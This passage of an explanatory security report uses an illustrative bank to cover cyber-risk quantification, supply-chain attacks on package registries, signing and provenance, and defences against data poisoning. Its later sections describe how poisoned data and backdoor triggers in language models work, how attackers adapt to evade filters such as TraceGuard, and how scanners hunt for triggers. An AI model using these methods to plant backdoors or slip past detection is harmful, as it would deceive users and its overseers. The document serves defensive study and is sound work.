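The calculation here is a simple form of FAIR, a widely known method for quantifying cyber risk. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss, then splits each into parts. Loss frequency depends on how often someone or something acts in a way that could cause a loss, and on the probability that the action succeeds. If thieves try to change the bank's labels 0.8 times a year and succeed a quarter of the time, the loss frequency is 0.2 per year.

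FAIR divides magnitude into primary loss, which follows directly from the event, and secondary loss, which comes from the reactions of customers, regulators and others. Secondary loss has its own probability, so if half of all tampering incidents led to a fine of €600,000, fines would add 0.2 × 0.5 × €600,000 = €60,000 to the expected annual loss. FAIR doesn't prescribe specific data or a specific distribution. Analysts can also report the chance of exceeding a given loss, such as the bank's 2% chance of losing more than €5 million to tampering in a year.

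Splitting an estimate helps when staff can check the parts. The bank's logs may show attempts to change labels, and hired testers can measure how often an attempt would succeed. But critics quoted by Risk.net in *Modelling cyber risk* call the results guesswork, and there is some support for this in FAIR's most detailed level, where analysts rate an attacker's ability as a percentile of all attackers. The FAIR Institute itself describes this measure as abstract rather than empirical. Analysts can skip that level, and should if they have no basis for the rating.

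NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* relies less on numbers. It combines the likelihood that an event starts with the likelihood that it does harm, and it accepts numerical scales, verbal scales or a mixture. According to the guide, numbers help compare costs and benefits but lose their rigour when they hide subjective judgements. Verbal ratings are easier to communicate, but different experts may reach very different ones. The guide also suggests repeating an assessment from a different starting point. A bank that began with a list of attackers would miss the app's change from cents to euros, while one that began by asking what could lower the fraud model's recall would have a better chance of finding it.

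The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* noted with approval that more recent NIST drafts on enterprise risk refer to Monte Carlo simulation and three-point estimates.

### How good the incident data are

A firm can check its estimates against published data. The main recent sources are the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), IBM's annual survey of breached organisations (2026), NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), and Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (*2026 DBIR*).

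| Source | How the data were gathered | Relevant finding | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Public records of over 150,000 incidents, with trends from 2008 to 2024 | 6.8% yearly chance of an incident at a typical financial firm; median loss of $603,000 across all sectors | Most records give no loss |
| IBM | Interviews about breaches at 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Average cost of $4.99 million, or $6.3 million in finance | Includes only breached organisations, so it gives no frequency |
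| NetDiligence | 10,402 insurance claims, 2020 to 2024 | Claims of $5 million or more: 0.7% at smaller firms, 24% at large ones | 98% of claims came from firms with revenue under $2 billion |
| Verizon | More than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries | More than 22,000 were confirmed data breaches | Counts incidents, not the firms that had none |

Losses in Cyentia's data are skewed, like those in the bank's simulation. The mean loss was $14 million, about 23 times the median, because a few very large losses dominate the total. A firm that used the median in the formula would badly underestimate its expected annual loss. In finance, the median was about $1 million, and one in twenty recorded losses exceeded $194 million.

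Even the typical loss depends on who collects the records. In Cyentia's study, the main dataset has a median loss of $950,000 for 2024. The median for incidents that the intelligence company Feedly gathered from media coverage that year is $28.5 million, 30 times as much. Cyentia attributes much of the difference to journalists' interest in large breaches, while its main data supplier serves insurers, who also care about small ones. The same study's trend analysis puts the 2024 median at $2.9 million.

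Cyentia calculates incident frequencies only for organisations already in its incident database. This leaves out firms that have never had a recorded incident, which pushes the estimates up. The database also misses incidents that never become public, which pushes the estimates down. Reports of recent incidents arrive late, so the number of incidents appeared to fall at the end of 2024 when it had not.

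Changes in method can also look like trends. Verizon found that stolen credentials started 13% of breaches, a smaller share than before, but Security Point Break (2026) reported that part of the drop came from a change in how Verizon classifies deception. Security vendors often count only what happens to their customers. TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026) warns that its figures are not a representative sample.

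None of these sources measures how often somebody secretly lowers a model's recall. IBM comes closest. More than 20% of the breached organisations it studied reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were weaknesses in the systems around the model, such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. IBM didn't say in its announcement how many of these breaches changed a model's answers.

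The bank's assumption of 0.2 tampering events a year looks high beside Cyentia's figures. It implies an 18% chance of at least one such event in a year, compared with 6.8% for recorded incidents of every kind at a typical financial firm. The bank might still be right, because recorded incidents don't include tampering that went unnoticed. Its own history can't settle the question either, because five years without tampering don't rule out a rate three times its estimate. At 0.6 events a year, the bank would still have a 5% chance of going five years without one.

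This uncertainty undermines the ranking more than the decision to spend on faster detection. Tampering would rank above accidental errors if it happened 0.22 times a year instead of 0.2, so the bank should treat the two as tied. Even if tampering happened only 0.07 times a year, shortening each incident by 20 days would save €140,000 a year. Faster detection would also save €350,000 a year on accidental errors, which the bank can count in its own records, so a detection system costing €300,000 a year would still pay for itself.

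### Attackers who adapt and suppliers that fail together

Attackers who meet a new defence may wait, choose another target, add resources or change their method. NIST's guide calls this threat shifting. If the bank protects its label store, a thief could edit the model file instead. Suppose tighter permissions halve label tampering to 0.1 events a year, but half of the deterred thieves find another route and do the same damage. The bank then saves €115,000 a year instead of €230,000. It should estimate a control's effect on every scenario that the same attacker could choose.

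Attackers' tools change too, and published data lag behind them. Verizon (2026) acknowledged in May that its latest report used data from 2025, before the newest frontier AI models appeared. A frequency estimated from such data needs a wider range, especially at the upper end, and staff should revise the estimate when they learn of new kinds of attack.

Adding up expected annual losses can hide the risk of relying on a shared supplier. Suppose the bank's fraud model and its store of snapshots each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, both would happen in the same year only once in 400 years on average. But both run on the same cloud company's machines, and if that company caused every failure, they would fail together once in 20 years. The expected annual losses from the two failures would add up to the same total in either case. If losing the snapshots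 also made the fraud model slower to restore, that total would be too low.

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest report, up from 30% a year earlier, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. Because Cyentia chose the incidents for their size, they show how severe a shared failure can be but not how often to expect one.

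A simulation can account for shared suppliers by first determining at random whether the cloud company fails in each simulated year, then applying any failure to every component that depends on it. The bank can find those components in its inventory. It still has to guess how often the cloud company fails badly enough to matter, and it should try several values to see whether its decisions change.

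## Preventing and exposing unauthorised changes to data

An organisation needs both to limit who can change its data and to detect any change before training a model on it, because an intruder with a stolen password has all of its owner's access. Hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs expose changes. They work on the bits in a file, regardless of what the file means, so they are fast and precise but can't detect a false statement that was there from the start. The invented bank's figures are again illustrative.

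### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 256-bit code called a hash. Changing one label in the file from "fraud" to "genuine" gives a completely different hash. Two files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. If the bank records a label file's hash on Monday and gets the same hash on Sunday, it can safely conclude that the file hasn't changed.

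A digital signature protects against an intruder who changes a file and replaces its recorded hash to match. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. The signer's software hashes the file and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software hashes the file again and uses the public key to check the signature against the new hash. Without the private key, an intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered file. A valid signature identifies the key that signed this exact version of the file, but it identifies the person only if that person has kept the private key secret.

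An intruder could still delete a signed file, or put back an old version whose signature remains valid. An append-only log exposes both. Each entry describes a change, and the software hashes it together with the previous entry's hash:

*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*e*<sub>n</sub>, *h*<sub>n−1</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>n</sub> is the new entry and H is the hash function. Editing entry 40 changes *h*<sub>40</sub> and every hash after it. An administrator who controlled the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the bank sends the latest hash every night to its internal auditors, who store it where the administrator can't change it. A recalculated chain would no longer match the hash they hold.

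### From a label file to a training run

The bank could combine the three tools to protect its fraud labels as follows:

1. The contractor signs each day's file of labels. The bank's intake program checks the signature and rejects the file if the check fails.
2. The intake program adds the bank's own signature and writes the file's hash, source and arrival time to the log.
3. When an analyst corrects a label, the store keeps the original and adds the correction as a new entry with the analyst's signature.
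4. On Saturday night, a program lists the files in the 90-day training window with their hashes. The head of fraud operations signs the list.
5. On Sunday, the training job recalculates every hash, checks every signature, and compares the log with the auditors' copy.
6. If any check fails, the job stops before training, and last week's model stays in use while staff investigate. Otherwise the job trains the new model, signs the model file, and logs which list of labels it used.

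The NSA likewise advises organisations to abort training if the database fails its check, and then audit the whole database. If each record is a kilobyte, the 90 million records total 90 gigabytes, which a server hashing 500 megabytes a second can check in three minutes.

False alarms cost more than the computing. If using a week-old model lowers recall by half a percentage point, the bank loses an extra €2,500 a day, or €17,500 by the following Sunday. Training on tampered labels that cut recall to 60% would cost €700,000 over the same week. Stopping training after an alarm therefore pays for itself if at least one alarm in 40 is real. An alarm caused by a forgotten signature should take an hour to resolve, so the true cost of a false alarm is probably lower.

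The NSA acknowledges that an append-only store conflicts with the need to delete old records. The bank can store the records elsewhere and keep only their hashes in the log, so that deleting a record leaves the chain of hashes intact.

None of these checks would stop the bribed contractor, because the 250 false labels would arrive with a genuine signature. The checks also wouldn't detect that the mobile app had started sending euros instead of cents. Hashes also need a trusted original for comparison. Image datasets that use hashes to protect against expired websites have one, but the NSA points out that pages crawled from the open web don't.

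### The ten practices

The NSA wrote its guidance of May 2025 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It lists ten practices, which fall into four groups according to what they mainly protect:

| Mainly protects | Practices, with their numbers in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Use reliable sources and track provenance (1); verify data with hashes in storage and transit (2); sign the original data and every revision (3) |
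| Integrity and confidentiality | Process data on trusted infrastructure (4); classify data and control access (5) |
| Confidentiality | Encrypt data (6); use certified storage (7); apply privacy-preserving techniques such as masking (8); delete data securely (9) |
| All of these | Reassess the risks continually (10) |

Access control, hashes, signatures and provenance records matter most for integrity. Access control reduces the number of people who can make a bad change, while hashes and signatures expose changes made outside the approved process. Provenance records help staff find everything else that came from the same source as the bad data. Encryption contributes less to integrity than its prominence in security policies suggests. It protects the data on a stolen disk, but a thief who logs in with an analyst's password can still read and edit the labels.

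### Limiting who can change what

The bank gives each task its own identity, meaning an account with only the permissions that the task requires:

| Identity (illustrative) | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Read labels and logs | Change anything |
| Analyst | Add or correct one label at a time | Start training or release a model |
| Training job | Read the signed labels and write a model file to a holding area | Change labels or reach the payment machines |
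| Release job | Copy an approved model file to the payment machines | Change labels or train a model |

If training, deployment and label editing use separate accounts, an attacker who takes over the training job could still produce a bad model, but couldn't put it into use or alter the labels to hide the cause. With one shared administrator account, the attacker could do all three.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. If the training job receives a new password each Sunday that expires after twelve hours, a copy stolen during the run will no longer work by Monday evening. The same rule for developers' passwords would have stopped the thief in the LiteLLM example.

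Two-person approval means that a second person must confirm a change before it takes effect. The bank could require it for every bulk change to labels and every model release. Requiring it for every single label would double the analysts' work, but a second analyst could recheck a random 2% of the contractor's decisions. The chance that this sample includes at least one of 250 false labels is

1 − 0.98<sup>250</sup> ≈ 99.4%

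The sample would contain five on average. The second analyst might take those for honest mistakes, so the bank should also look at what the disputed payments have in common.

The bank applies the same caution to software by fixing package versions. It records the exact version and hash of every package its training job uses, and the job rejects any package that doesn't match. The hash is needed because a version label alone can't be trusted, as the attack on Trivy showed.

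The bank still has to update its packages eventually, but waiting a day after a release before installing it avoids most malicious releases. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 12 attacks in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. Half of the releases were online for about three hours or less. A strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41, including those of LiteLLM, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40. The delay works partly because other people install or scan the new release first, so it might protect less well if everybody waited.

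### Signed models

A model release usually includes settings and text-processing files as well as weights. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that covers all of these files with one signature. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes and signs the list, so changing any listed file makes verification fail.

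Publishers can sign data with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to the signer's login. Sigstore uses a key that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public append-only log. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), this greatly reduces the work of managing keys.

Some large publishers have adopted the standard, although signatures protect only users who check them. Since March 2025, the chip maker Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has built a prototype with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when developers upload them.

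Signatures also protect only the files they cover. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates, the text that a program wraps around a user's question before the model receives it. Editing a template can therefore change the model's answers without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) concludes that signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent the attack it describes by design, but that open model-sharing sites rarely do this.

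Compressed models leave a larger gap. Many people run quantized copies, whose weights have been rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantization produces a new file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. The person who made the copy can sign it, but that signature can't show that they made it from the developer's weights without tampering. To check that, someone has to repeat the quantization and get an identical file.

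*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the compression with certainty, partly because the format has no fields for the compiler and other build details. The full-precision weights and other inputs were available for 148 of the repositories.

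The researchers then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they matched none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor. Publishers could therefore make many more files reproducible by recording those details. An approximate match isn't enough to rule out tampering, because a targeted edit passed the researchers' statistical test for it.

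The bank can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original of its language model, compressing it in-house, and signing the result.

### Build provenance and SLSA

Software packages need a similar link between the code that developers review and the file that users install. Build provenance is a signed record of the code that went into a package, the system that built it, and the build instructions. The open standard SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust that record.

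At Build Level 2 of the SLSA standard, a hosted service builds the package and signs the provenance. This stops an outsider from passing off a package as coming from somebody else's project. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build, so that one build can't influence another or reach the keys that sign the provenance. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track for the earlier stages of writing, reviewing and managing code (SLSA, 2025).

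Provenance has become common but far from universal. Santos-Grueiro sampled regularly updated packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones.

Installation tools can use this evidence to refuse any release with weaker provenance than an earlier one. The tool pnpm offers such a rule, which flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases. It couldn't flag the malicious LiteLLM releases because the project had never published provenance before the attack. Santos-Grueiro judged that the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding provenance of their own.

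An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications, showed how much depends on the build service. According to SLSA (2026), a misconfigured workflow (a file of instructions that a build service runs automatically) executed the attackers' code with the project's permissions. The code planted altered files in a cache. When the release workflow later used that cache, the attackers' code copied the workflow's temporary credential from the machine's memory and published 84 malicious package files with valid provenance.

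GitHub, which runs npm, had promised in *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) that such credentials could not be stolen or reused. They expire quickly, but the attackers used this one while it was still valid. npm's built-in provenance meets only SLSA Level 2. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked the attack by keeping the cache and the credential out of the attackers' reach.

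### The Miasma worm

Even a perfectly isolated build would not have prevented the next large attack, in which a self-spreading program named Miasma appeared in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat npm packages on 1 June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). Installing an infected version ran Miasma, which searched the machine for credentials to cloud services, code repositories and package libraries, then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained.

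*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains how attackers who had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account used it to publish packages to npm. Red Hat protected its main branch, the official version of the code, so nobody could change it without a review. The attackers instead created temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code, and added a publishing workflow with the same filename as the real one. npm accepted the packages because it checked the organisation, repository and filename, which were all correct, but not the branch.

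The provenance was valid because Red Hat's repository had produced the packages. The public log recorded the name of a temporary branch that had existed for about a second, but nobody's software compared that name with the branch Red Hat normally used for releases. SLSA's Level 3 would not have helped, since the attackers wrote the build instructions themselves and did not need to interfere with another build.

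Red Hat could have prevented the attack with either of two optional settings. The first allows publishing only from protected branches. The second, staged publishing, holds each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the general release of staged publishing on 22 May, ten days before the attack. This setting would have stopped the automated releases unless the attackers also controlled the second factor. Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a staged package only after a malware scan, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

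Shorter-lived credentials might have helped too. CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026) claims that criminals had had the stolen credentials for nearly seven weeks. CybelAngel sells monitoring for such leaks, and Proulx considered the initial theft unconfirmed.

Organisations that used the packages could have kept out the malicious versions by waiting a day before installing new releases, because npm had removed those versions by that evening. Microsoft recommended pinning package versions and turning off scripts that run during installation. Red Hat already removed such scripts before deploying code to its customer web console, and it published no new version of the console during the attack, according to its *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026).

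Turning off installation scripts soon became less effective. Microsoft described a later Miasma campaign whose code ran when a program loaded the package. On 5 June, attackers planted files in one of Microsoft's code repositories instead of using packages. Kurmi (2026) reported in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* that the files ran malware when a developer opened the project in an editor or AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that day. The attackers used a contributor's account they had already exploited on 19 May, so its owner may never have replaced the stolen credentials.

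The bank could repeat npm's mistake if its release job accepted any model file that the training job had signed. A thief with an engineer's account could run the training job with an altered script, and the resulting model would have a valid signature. The release job should also check that the script came from the reviewed branch and that the labels came from Saturday's signed list. A model trained by approved code on approved labels could still be wrong, so the bank also has to screen the data and test the model.

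### What the controls cost

Checking the branch could expose Miasma, but it also produces many false alarms. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the full signing identity changes, including the branch or version tag. It raised alerts for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases, largely because many projects sign each release under a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags cut this to 13.9%, but the rule would then have missed Miasma, which only the branch revealed. A compromise is to accept any tag but still check branches, which reduced the alerts in one sample from 690 to 232.

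Signing keys need ongoing management. If a thief copies the private key of the head of fraud operations, the bank can't trust anything signed with it after the theft, but it can use the log to identify earlier signatures. The bank should keep important keys in hardware that signs files without revealing the key, and decide who signs when a keyholder is ill. The NSA recommends signature methods that a future quantum computer couldn't break, so the bank may have to replace its current ones.

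Sigstore removes much of this work but has drawbacks. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), which drew on interviews with 17 security practitioners, found that integration difficulties, privacy concerns and organisational obstacles still held back its use. A bank that doesn't want its employees' identities in a public log can run a private copy of the service.

Strict rules also slow down repairs. With pnpm's rule switched on, the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages wouldn't install. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix to semver, a widely used package, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance in 2023. A one-day delay also leaves a known weakness open for another day. The bank could let two named engineers jointly waive the delay when attackers are already exploiting the weakness, and record each waiver in the log.

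## Checking data and models for poisoning and drift

A valid signature on a label file doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct, so the bank also has to check what its data mean and how its models behave. It starts with the checks that need the fewest resources, because they clear away simple errors that would distort the results of later ones. The invented bank's figures are again illustrative.

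| Check | When the bank runs it | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | As records arrive | An account opened in month 13 | A €500 payment recorded as €5 |
| Duplicate removal | Before dividing data into training and test sets | A batch that a pipeline wrote twice | One payment stored under two numbers |
| Outlier and poison filters | Before training | A rare phrase that always comes with the label "genuine" | Poison that resembles normal records |
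| Tests of the trained model | Before release | A model with 60% recall | A backdoor whose trigger no tester uses |
| Monitoring in use | Every day | A shift towards larger payments | New fraud that looks like ordinary payments |

### Rules and duplicates

A format rule tests whether a value has the right form, and a range rule tests whether it lies between set limits. Rules for single records would miss the app's change from cents to euros, but a rule for whole batches would catch it. If the median app payment was €40 yesterday and is €0.40 today, the pipeline can stop before the batch reaches the model. Other rules compare two fields, such as a rule that no account can open after its first payment. When a supplier swaps days and months, some accounts break this rule.

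The NSA recommends checking before training that metadata are complete and consistent. The bank could exclude from its training data any payment without a currency code and any label without a confirmation date.

Exact duplicates are easy to remove because each payment has its own number. The NSA suggests fuzzy matching to find near-duplicate records, but this could also flag a customer's monthly rent payments, which look alike and are all real. Fuzzy matching suits the bank's retrieval index better. If two copies of a procedure differ only in one missing step, someone should find out why the step is missing.

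### How poison filters work

The simplest filter removes outliers, the records least like the rest. This works badly on fraud data because frauds are rare and unusual, so the filter would throw away many of the examples the model most needs. It also misses poisoned records that look normal. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had been slightly altered but kept their original labels.

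The NSA also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data, but this did little to stop the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of poisoning that an attacker can't easily hide. A few poisoned examples can outweigh a large amount of clean data only if they all push the model in the same direction, and this tends to leave a pattern. For instance, an attacker who wants a model to connect many different pictures with one phrase has to repeat the phrase beside pictures that have little in common.

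TraceGuard filters datasets of images paired with text. An existing model turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The software takes six measurements of every pair. Some test whether similar images have similar texts, and vice versa. Others count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its image's neighbours better.

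TraceGuard combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place a pair in the top 10%. A clean but unusual pair may rank high in one or two, while a poisoned pair tends to rank high in several. TraceGuard then sets a cut-off where the suspect pairs' counts are well above the rest. If the suspect pairs share an uncommon phrase, it may instead remove every pair that contains the phrase. Neither method needs an advance estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. In tests on five attacks, removing a fixed 5% of the data left the attacks succeeding at least 59% of the time, while TraceGuard's own cut-off reduced every attack's success rate to about 3% or less.

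Across 19 versions of poisoning attacks, the TraceGuard filter removed an average of 98.44% of the poisoned data and 5.38% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.90% of the poisoned data and 23.04% of the clean data.

Suppose a developer filters a million clean items with this recall and false positive rate, and an attacker needs 250 poisoned items to survive, the number that was enough to make language models produce gibberish. The attacker must get *N* items into the dataset, where

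*N* × (1 − 0.9844) = 250, so *N* ≈ 16,000

With the filter, an attacker has to plant 64 times as much poison. The filter also removes 53,800 of the developer's clean items, whether or not there is an attack. If only 250 poisoned items had entered, about four would survive. One in every 220 removed items would be poisoned, so a removal is weak evidence against whoever supplied the item.

The calculation probably overstates how well the filter works. In the example, 16,000 poisoned items make up 1.6% of the dataset, and when Li and colleagues tested one attack at different poisoning rates, TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates below 5%. It also removed 5% to 10% of the data from unpoisoned single-source datasets and 20% from an unpoisoned mixture. High recall doesn't guarantee safety either. In one attack, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack still worked 94% of the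 time.

Attackers who know how the filter works can evade it more effectively. The researchers alternated between two wordings of the target text, which cut the filter's recall on one attack to 12.67% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%. But evasion sometimes weakens the attack. Disguising both images and text in another attack cut recall to 1%, but also reduced the attack's success rate without a filter from 87% to 8%.

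### Learning from a few confirmed poisons

SAGE, published in October 2026, needs a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. Earlier filters of this type compare new data with 100 to 10,000 examples that are all assumed to be clean. According to research that Han and colleagues cite, a single poisoned image among 100 made one such filter perform worse than guessing.

In its main tests, SAGE used 22 confirmed images: two clean ones from each of ten classes, such as "cat" or "truck", and two poisons. The software measures the similarity *s*<sub>j</sub> between a new image and each confirmed image *j*, then calculates

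score = Σ *w*<sub>j</sub> *g*<sub>j</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>j</sub>, with *w*<sub>j</sub> = exp(*τ s*<sub>j</sub>)

where *g*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The number *τ* sets how heavily the closest matches count. An image equally similar to all 22 scores 2/22, or 0.09. If *τ* is 13 and the image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to the clean images, it scores 0.95. SAGE removes anything that scores 0.5 or more.

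On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small images, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned images designed to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. After this filtering, the attacks worked at most 5% of the time. SAGE removed fewer than 1,000 images, of which a third to a half were clean. A rival method removed about 20,000 to get the same protection against one of the attacks. Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SAGE found 126 of 250 poisoned images there, which still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

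Backdoors were harder to stop. Four of them worked on 90% to 94% of images without a defence and on 13% to 46% after SAGE. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the method. They suggest that such an attacker could make the poisons less alike, though this would probably weaken each one.

Neither filter has been shown to work on payment records, but the bank can adapt their ideas. Staff can search the contractor's decisions for payments that resemble any false labels a second analyst has found. They can also count phrases among the payments that customers reported. If the contractor normally confirms 60% of reports as fraud, the chance that 20 unrelated reports with the same phrase would all be labelled "genuine" is 0.4<sup>20</sup>, or about one in 90 million. The count has to leave out unreported payments, because almost all of those are genuine, whatever phrases they contain.

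An attacker could avoid the phrase count by making the trigger a combination of amount and hour. The bank could therefore train a second model without the contractor's labels and run it on the payments that the contractor reviewed. With 80% recall, this model would flag about 200 of the 250 frauds that the bribed employee marked as genuine, while the second analyst's 2% sample would include only about five.

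### Scanning a language model for backdoors

Researchers at Microsoft have built a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger, which ordinary tests before release would probably miss. Microsoft describes three signatures on which it relies:

- **Unusual attention.** Attention is the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, which shows up as two triangles in a chart of attention. The model's output also becomes much more predictable.
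- **Leaked poison.** A backdoored model tends to memorise its poisoned training examples more strongly than its clean ones, and can be made to repeat them.
- **Fuzzy triggers.** Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 settings for how it picks words. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output, places each one before some harmless questions, and scores the string on attention, predictability and how far the answers depart from normal. It then tries the ten best candidates on more prompts to see whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

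The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

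The scanner needs the model's weights, so a firm that rents a model over the internet can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The search for triggers requires no assumptions about the attacker's aim, but the final step requires a measure of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated phrases and another for insecure code, and a different aim might require a third. They also assumed that the attacker had trained the backdoor into the model. An attacker who edits a few neurons directly, as Zeng and colleagues did, may leave little poisoned text for the model to leak.

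The scanner may also miss triggers that are topics rather than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor concerned an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. This result casts doubt on the scanner's premise, but the experiment used a single sampling setting and very short texts, and it did not test the whole scanner.

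The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Models contain many harmless rules that work like triggers, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any hidden rule would produce constant false alarms. Microsoft's results show that this claim is too strong for fixed phrases, but the problem with measuring harm suggests that it is partly right for other triggers.

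In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave the defender that knowledge and still found the task hard. They built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. Methods that searched for a trigger using a model's gradients never found one. They found jailbreaks instead, strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. A cruder method inserted about 24,000 random tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, so they showed only that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. Trying every three-token sequence from a list that long would take about 14 trillion tests.

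A firm that has both a fine-tuned model and the original can compare them to look for poisoning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison that makes a model insert particular content whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a short verse, with no trigger phrase. The method gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three on which the models' next-token predictions differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, it gave few false alarms and was better at detecting stronger poison. The method can't identify a poisoned task that isn't on its list, and the 60% threshold misses poison that works only half the time.

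The bank can scan its downloaded language model with Microsoft's method. That method won't work on the fraud model, which doesn't produce text, so the bank has to protect it by checking the labels and watching the results.

### Test cases with known answers

The bank uses its 300 daily test frauds to measure recall and a few fixed test payments to detect unexpected changes in the scoring system. After each Sunday's release, it records the exact score the new model gives each fixed payment, then sends those payments through the live system every hour. Until the next release, the same payment with the same account history should get the same score. Customers' habits can't affect that score, so if it changes, the cause lies in the pipeline, the software, the hardware or the model file. One changed score is enough to start an investigation, whereas a small fall in recall takes days to confirm.

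People who can edit labels shouldn't see the test cases, because an insider who knew them could tamper with the labels without changing the model's results on those cases. The test cases must also stay out of the training data. The bank should regularly add newly confirmed frauds to the set used to measure recall, since a model that still catches last year's scams may miss newer ones.

The bank could ask the language model every morning what staff must do before changing a supplier's account details. An answer that leaves out the phone call would reveal that the procedure had been edited. Shelby notes that an AI system may give different answers to the same input, so the bank should ask the question several times and check that each answer includes the call, however it is worded.

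### Measuring drift

Banks commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). It divides a feature's values into bands and compares the share of payments in each band now, *p*, with the share in the training data, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

Suppose 60% of payments in the training data were small, 30% medium and 10% large, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The index is

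(−0.10) × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0 + 0.10 × ln(0.20/0.10) ≈ 0.018 + 0.069 ≈ 0.09

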